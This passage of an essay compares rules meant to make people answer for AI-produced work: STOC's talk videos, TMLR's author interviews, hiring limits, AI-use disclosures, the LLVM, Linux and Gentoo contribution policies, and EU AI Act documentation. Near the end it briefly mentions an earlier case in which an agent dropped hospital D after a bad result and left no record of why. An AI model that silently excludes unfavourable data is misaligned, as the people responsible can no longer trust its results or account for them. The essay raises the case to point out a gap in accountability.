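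But STOC uses the videos only for reviewing and won't publish them, presumably to spare authors the work of polishing a public talk. Later readers will have to rely on the paper. The rules help them by requiring the first twelve pages to explain the main ideas to theorists outside the paper's specialty, and by letting the committee reject a poorly explained paper without a full review.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos either. Watching all 1,665 videos once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. That is manageable, but the organisers expect reviewers to use the videos mainly when they want help with a proof or suspect that the authors don't understand it.

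A recording also leaves out questions, although the organisers say they are worried about authors who can't answer them. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls a question he couldn't answer as a new graduate student in 1985. He had spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. Without Sipser's question, he could have filled a 25-minute video with correct details and not shown that he lacked the intuition.

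Fortnow supports the video rule in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). He expects it to check that at least one author understands the paper and to add some work for people who generate papers from a few prompts. But he worries that reviewers will judge non-native English speakers more harshly and that the videos will strengthen unconscious biases, so he hopes reviewers will concentrate on the paper. However, the instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

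He also has doubts about other rules. The limit of five papers could hurt students whose adviser writes many, because the adviser may have to leave some papers out. Authors used to submit early results and extend them before publication. Now that submissions are public, they may wait longer to submit or use AI to rush the extensions. STOC calls its rules experiments and lets authors ask for exceptions. It will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos will affect which papers it accepts.

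### Asking authors about their own papers

The best evidence so far that such checks find a real problem comes from a small trial at the machine-learning journal TMLR. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without full review and invited their authors to talk. *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment but didn't appear. For the other seven papers, Shah interviewed the authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers.

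He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addresses or what a symbol means, and questions about technical details and choices in the experiments. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten papers.

The trial shows that some people submit papers they can't explain at all, and that a short conversation is enough to find this out. It doesn't show how common the problem is among better papers, because the papers in it were already heading for rejection. It also doesn't show that interviews can separate good papers from bad ones, because Shah interviewed nobody who had written a good paper for comparison.

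Some authors don't appear to read their own papers closely. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR that contain blank placeholders or notes such as an instruction to replace simulated results with real ones. Such notes suggest that nobody read the final version carefully, which an author would need to do before explaining it. Shah points out that they don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to mislead.

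From January 2027, TMLR will require interviews with some authors before it sends their submissions to reviewers, according to *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). An automated system will ask the questions because editors don't have time. Its designers based the questions on research into educational testing and evaluated them in an experiment with people. If the system works, each interview will cost the journal very little, and each author can get different questions.

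A group of theory faculty wants universities to do something similar when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes their statement, which recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. The statement also recommends that committees test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands the papers, for example with a blackboard talk or a longer, more mathematical interview.

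The two parts depend on each other. A committee can question someone closely about three papers but not about thirty, and a candidate who knows that only three will count has less reason to produce the other twenty-seven. The limit is also practical. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes similar limits in the UK's national evaluation of universities and at German and Dutch research funders. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. These examples don't show how well a committee can test understanding.

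A blackboard talk is a much stronger test than a video, because the committee can ask what happens if an assumption fails. But it is expensive, so departments can use it only for the few candidates they invite. Fortnow suggests that an AI could interview the rest about their papers, but expects departments to be uneasy with the idea.

### What a disclosure is for

Many institutions have chosen a less demanding rule and only ask authors to disclose how they used AI. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Bill Gasarch (2026), who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, wonders how anyone should use these disclosures. He imagines one author who came up with the questions and let AI supply all the answers, and another who let AI do both. As he understands it, STOC would not hold either against a paper. Authors then have no reason to lie, but reviewers have no obvious use for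 the information, since they should check every paper for mistakes and missing credit anyway.

In the comments below his post, one reader thinks the disclosures could help STOC write a better policy later. Another uses them to decide which papers to skip, reasoning that a paper its authors didn't bother to write isn't worth reading. Fortnow replies by asking why papers have acknowledgments or citations.

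If disclosures affect decisions, authors have a reason to be less open in them. Fortnow expects people to word disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. Editors may also fail to act on inadequate disclosures. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three papers he received for review within two months, all of which he judged to be largely or substantially AI-written. Each journal required a disclosure, but the authors had disclosed nothing or too little, and the editors told him they wouldn't act on it. This is one reviewer's experience, and he may have been wrong about some of the AI writing because he recognised it by its style.

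Even an honest disclosure contains very little of what a later reader needs. Readers can't learn why a proof works, or which earlier papers it drew on, from a note that an agent wrote it.

### Answering for a change to a program

Software projects face the same choice between asking for understanding and asking for a label, and three well-known ones have decided differently.

In early 2026 LLVM adopted a policy that requires a human in the loop. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before they ask anyone else to. They count as the author of the change and should be able to answer questions about it during review. They should also label changes that contain a lot of AI-written material. Agents may not post in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. The policy also bars people from using AI to fix the easy problems that LLVM sets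 aside for beginners to learn from.

The policy is mainly meant to protect the time of volunteer reviewers. Before AI, a contributor had usually spent longer writing a change than the reviewer would spend reading it. Now a contributor can spend a minute producing a change that takes an expert an afternoon to assess. LLVM therefore expects each contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, and a reviewer can stop reviewing one that isn't.

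The Linux kernel's guidelines mainly cover disclosure and legal responsibility. The description of each AI-assisted change includes a label with the tool's name and the model's version. Linux has long required contributors to sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code. An agent may not sign it, so a person has to review the agent's code and take responsibility for it. In April 2024, Gentoo, which publishes a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The ban doesn't cover other people's programs that Gentoo distributes, and it relies on contributors' honesty, since nobody can reliably recognise AI-written code by looking at it.

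LLVM's rule would have changed the billing project the most. At five seconds a line, reading 150,000 lines takes about 208 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, for code that the agents delivered in three days. Someone would have had to read it all before asking a colleague to review it, or else build the program in small pieces. The engineer who has to change the rounding six months later would then find at least one person who had read the code. If the reviews were public, as LLVM's are, the engineer could also read the reviewers' questions and the author's answers.

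That record covers only what the reviewers thought to ask. If nobody asked why the program rounds each tax amount before adding the amounts together, the reason won't be there. The author may also have left by then, or may have understood the code well enough to pass a review but never known why the agent chose that order. Still, a rule that makes a person read the code soon after it changes would deal with much of the comprehension debt that Ahmad's students ran into.

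The Linux label would help the engineer less with this problem but could help with others. If developers discover in two years that a certain model often made the same mistake with dates, they can search for every change that names that model. The reasons for a change still have to come from an older custom, which requires kernel developers to describe the problem they are solving and justify the solution. Under Gentoo's ban, the agents' version would never have existed, which avoids the problem but gives up everything the agents could have contributed.

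LLVM's rule has a similar but smaller drawback, because it limits a project to the amount of code that people can read. OpenAI's internal product, with a million lines and optional human review, could not have grown so fast under it. For a compiler that thousands of other programs depend on, the limit is probably worth accepting. A team writing a program it will use for a month may reasonably decide otherwise. Nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers know their code better in projects with such rules.

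### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties are legally binding, but they apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are used for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, grading exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise, and the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected and cleaned them, and include test logs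 and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot new risks and monitor how it works. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

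As written, Annex IV requires much of what a maintainer needs. If a company turned the hospital project into software that counts as a high-risk medical device, it would have to explain how it selected the training data, and that explanation should include the exclusion of hospital D. No other rule in the comparison requires this as directly.

The timing is less helpful, because the Act requires the explanation before the product goes on sale, which may be a year after the agent dropped D. By then the company may have only the agent's log, and someone could ask another agent to write a plausible reason from it. The logs that Article 12 requires won't contain the original decision, because they cover the finished system, not the run that built it. The signed test reports could preserve the bad result at D, but a company might argue that an early experiment isn't a test it has to report.

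Few outsiders will read the documentation. Authorities can demand it, and so can the outside body that assesses a medical device, but for most of the listed uses companies assess their own systems. Buyers get instructions, not the full documentation. A maintainer who works for the provider can use the documentation if the provider wrote it for engineers as well as inspectors.

These duties don't apply to most work from long autonomous runs. The Act regulates only AI systems, so an ordinary billing program, a C compiler or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is exempt even if agents wrote all of it. The Act also exempts military systems, AI developed only for scientific research, and research and testing before a product goes on the market. A system for one of the listed uses can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow, minor task and doesn't build profiles of people.

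The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly while the technical standards were unfinished. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet of what the documentation will be like or whether anyone will use it.

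Companies also complain about the cost. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. Agents have probably made the documentation cheaper to write since then, but they have also made it easier to satisfy every item in Annex IV with hundreds of pages that no employee has read.

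### When an AI writes the explanation

Under all of these rules, a person can give an explanation that an AI wrote. A STOC author can read out an AI-written script, and an LLVM contributor can paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot and return its answers. TMLR will also ask every author for a sentence or two on how a paper fits into their research plans, which a model can write in seconds, and it doesn't intend to enforce this strictly.

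Fortnow thinks reviewers would easily recognise an AI-written script from the video, and that generating a whole video of an author explaining a paper is still too expensive, though it probably won't be for long. A better reply is that an AI's help does no harm if the person ends up understanding the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the code scored highest on the quiz. An author who spends a week asking Claude about a proof, and can then explain it without help, has done what the STOC organisers want.

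A rule therefore works better if it tests what the person knows than if it asks for something in writing. The committee at a blackboard can ask a question that the candidate didn't prepare for. Shah did this in a few minutes with basic questions. An LLVM reviewer can also do it, for example by asking what the changed code will do with an unusual input. But an author who replies in writing can still get help with the answer. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to question the people who signed the documentation.

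Even a good test of the author can't recover the reasons for decisions an agent made alone. A proof's author can learn afterwards why it works, because everything needed for that is in the proof. But the researcher who signs the hospital paper may understand the method perfectly and still not know why the agent dropped D on day two, since no person made that decision. Questioning the researcher can reveal that they don't know, but recovering the reason would take a record from the run itself, with the reason entered before the agent saw the result. None of these rules requires such a record.
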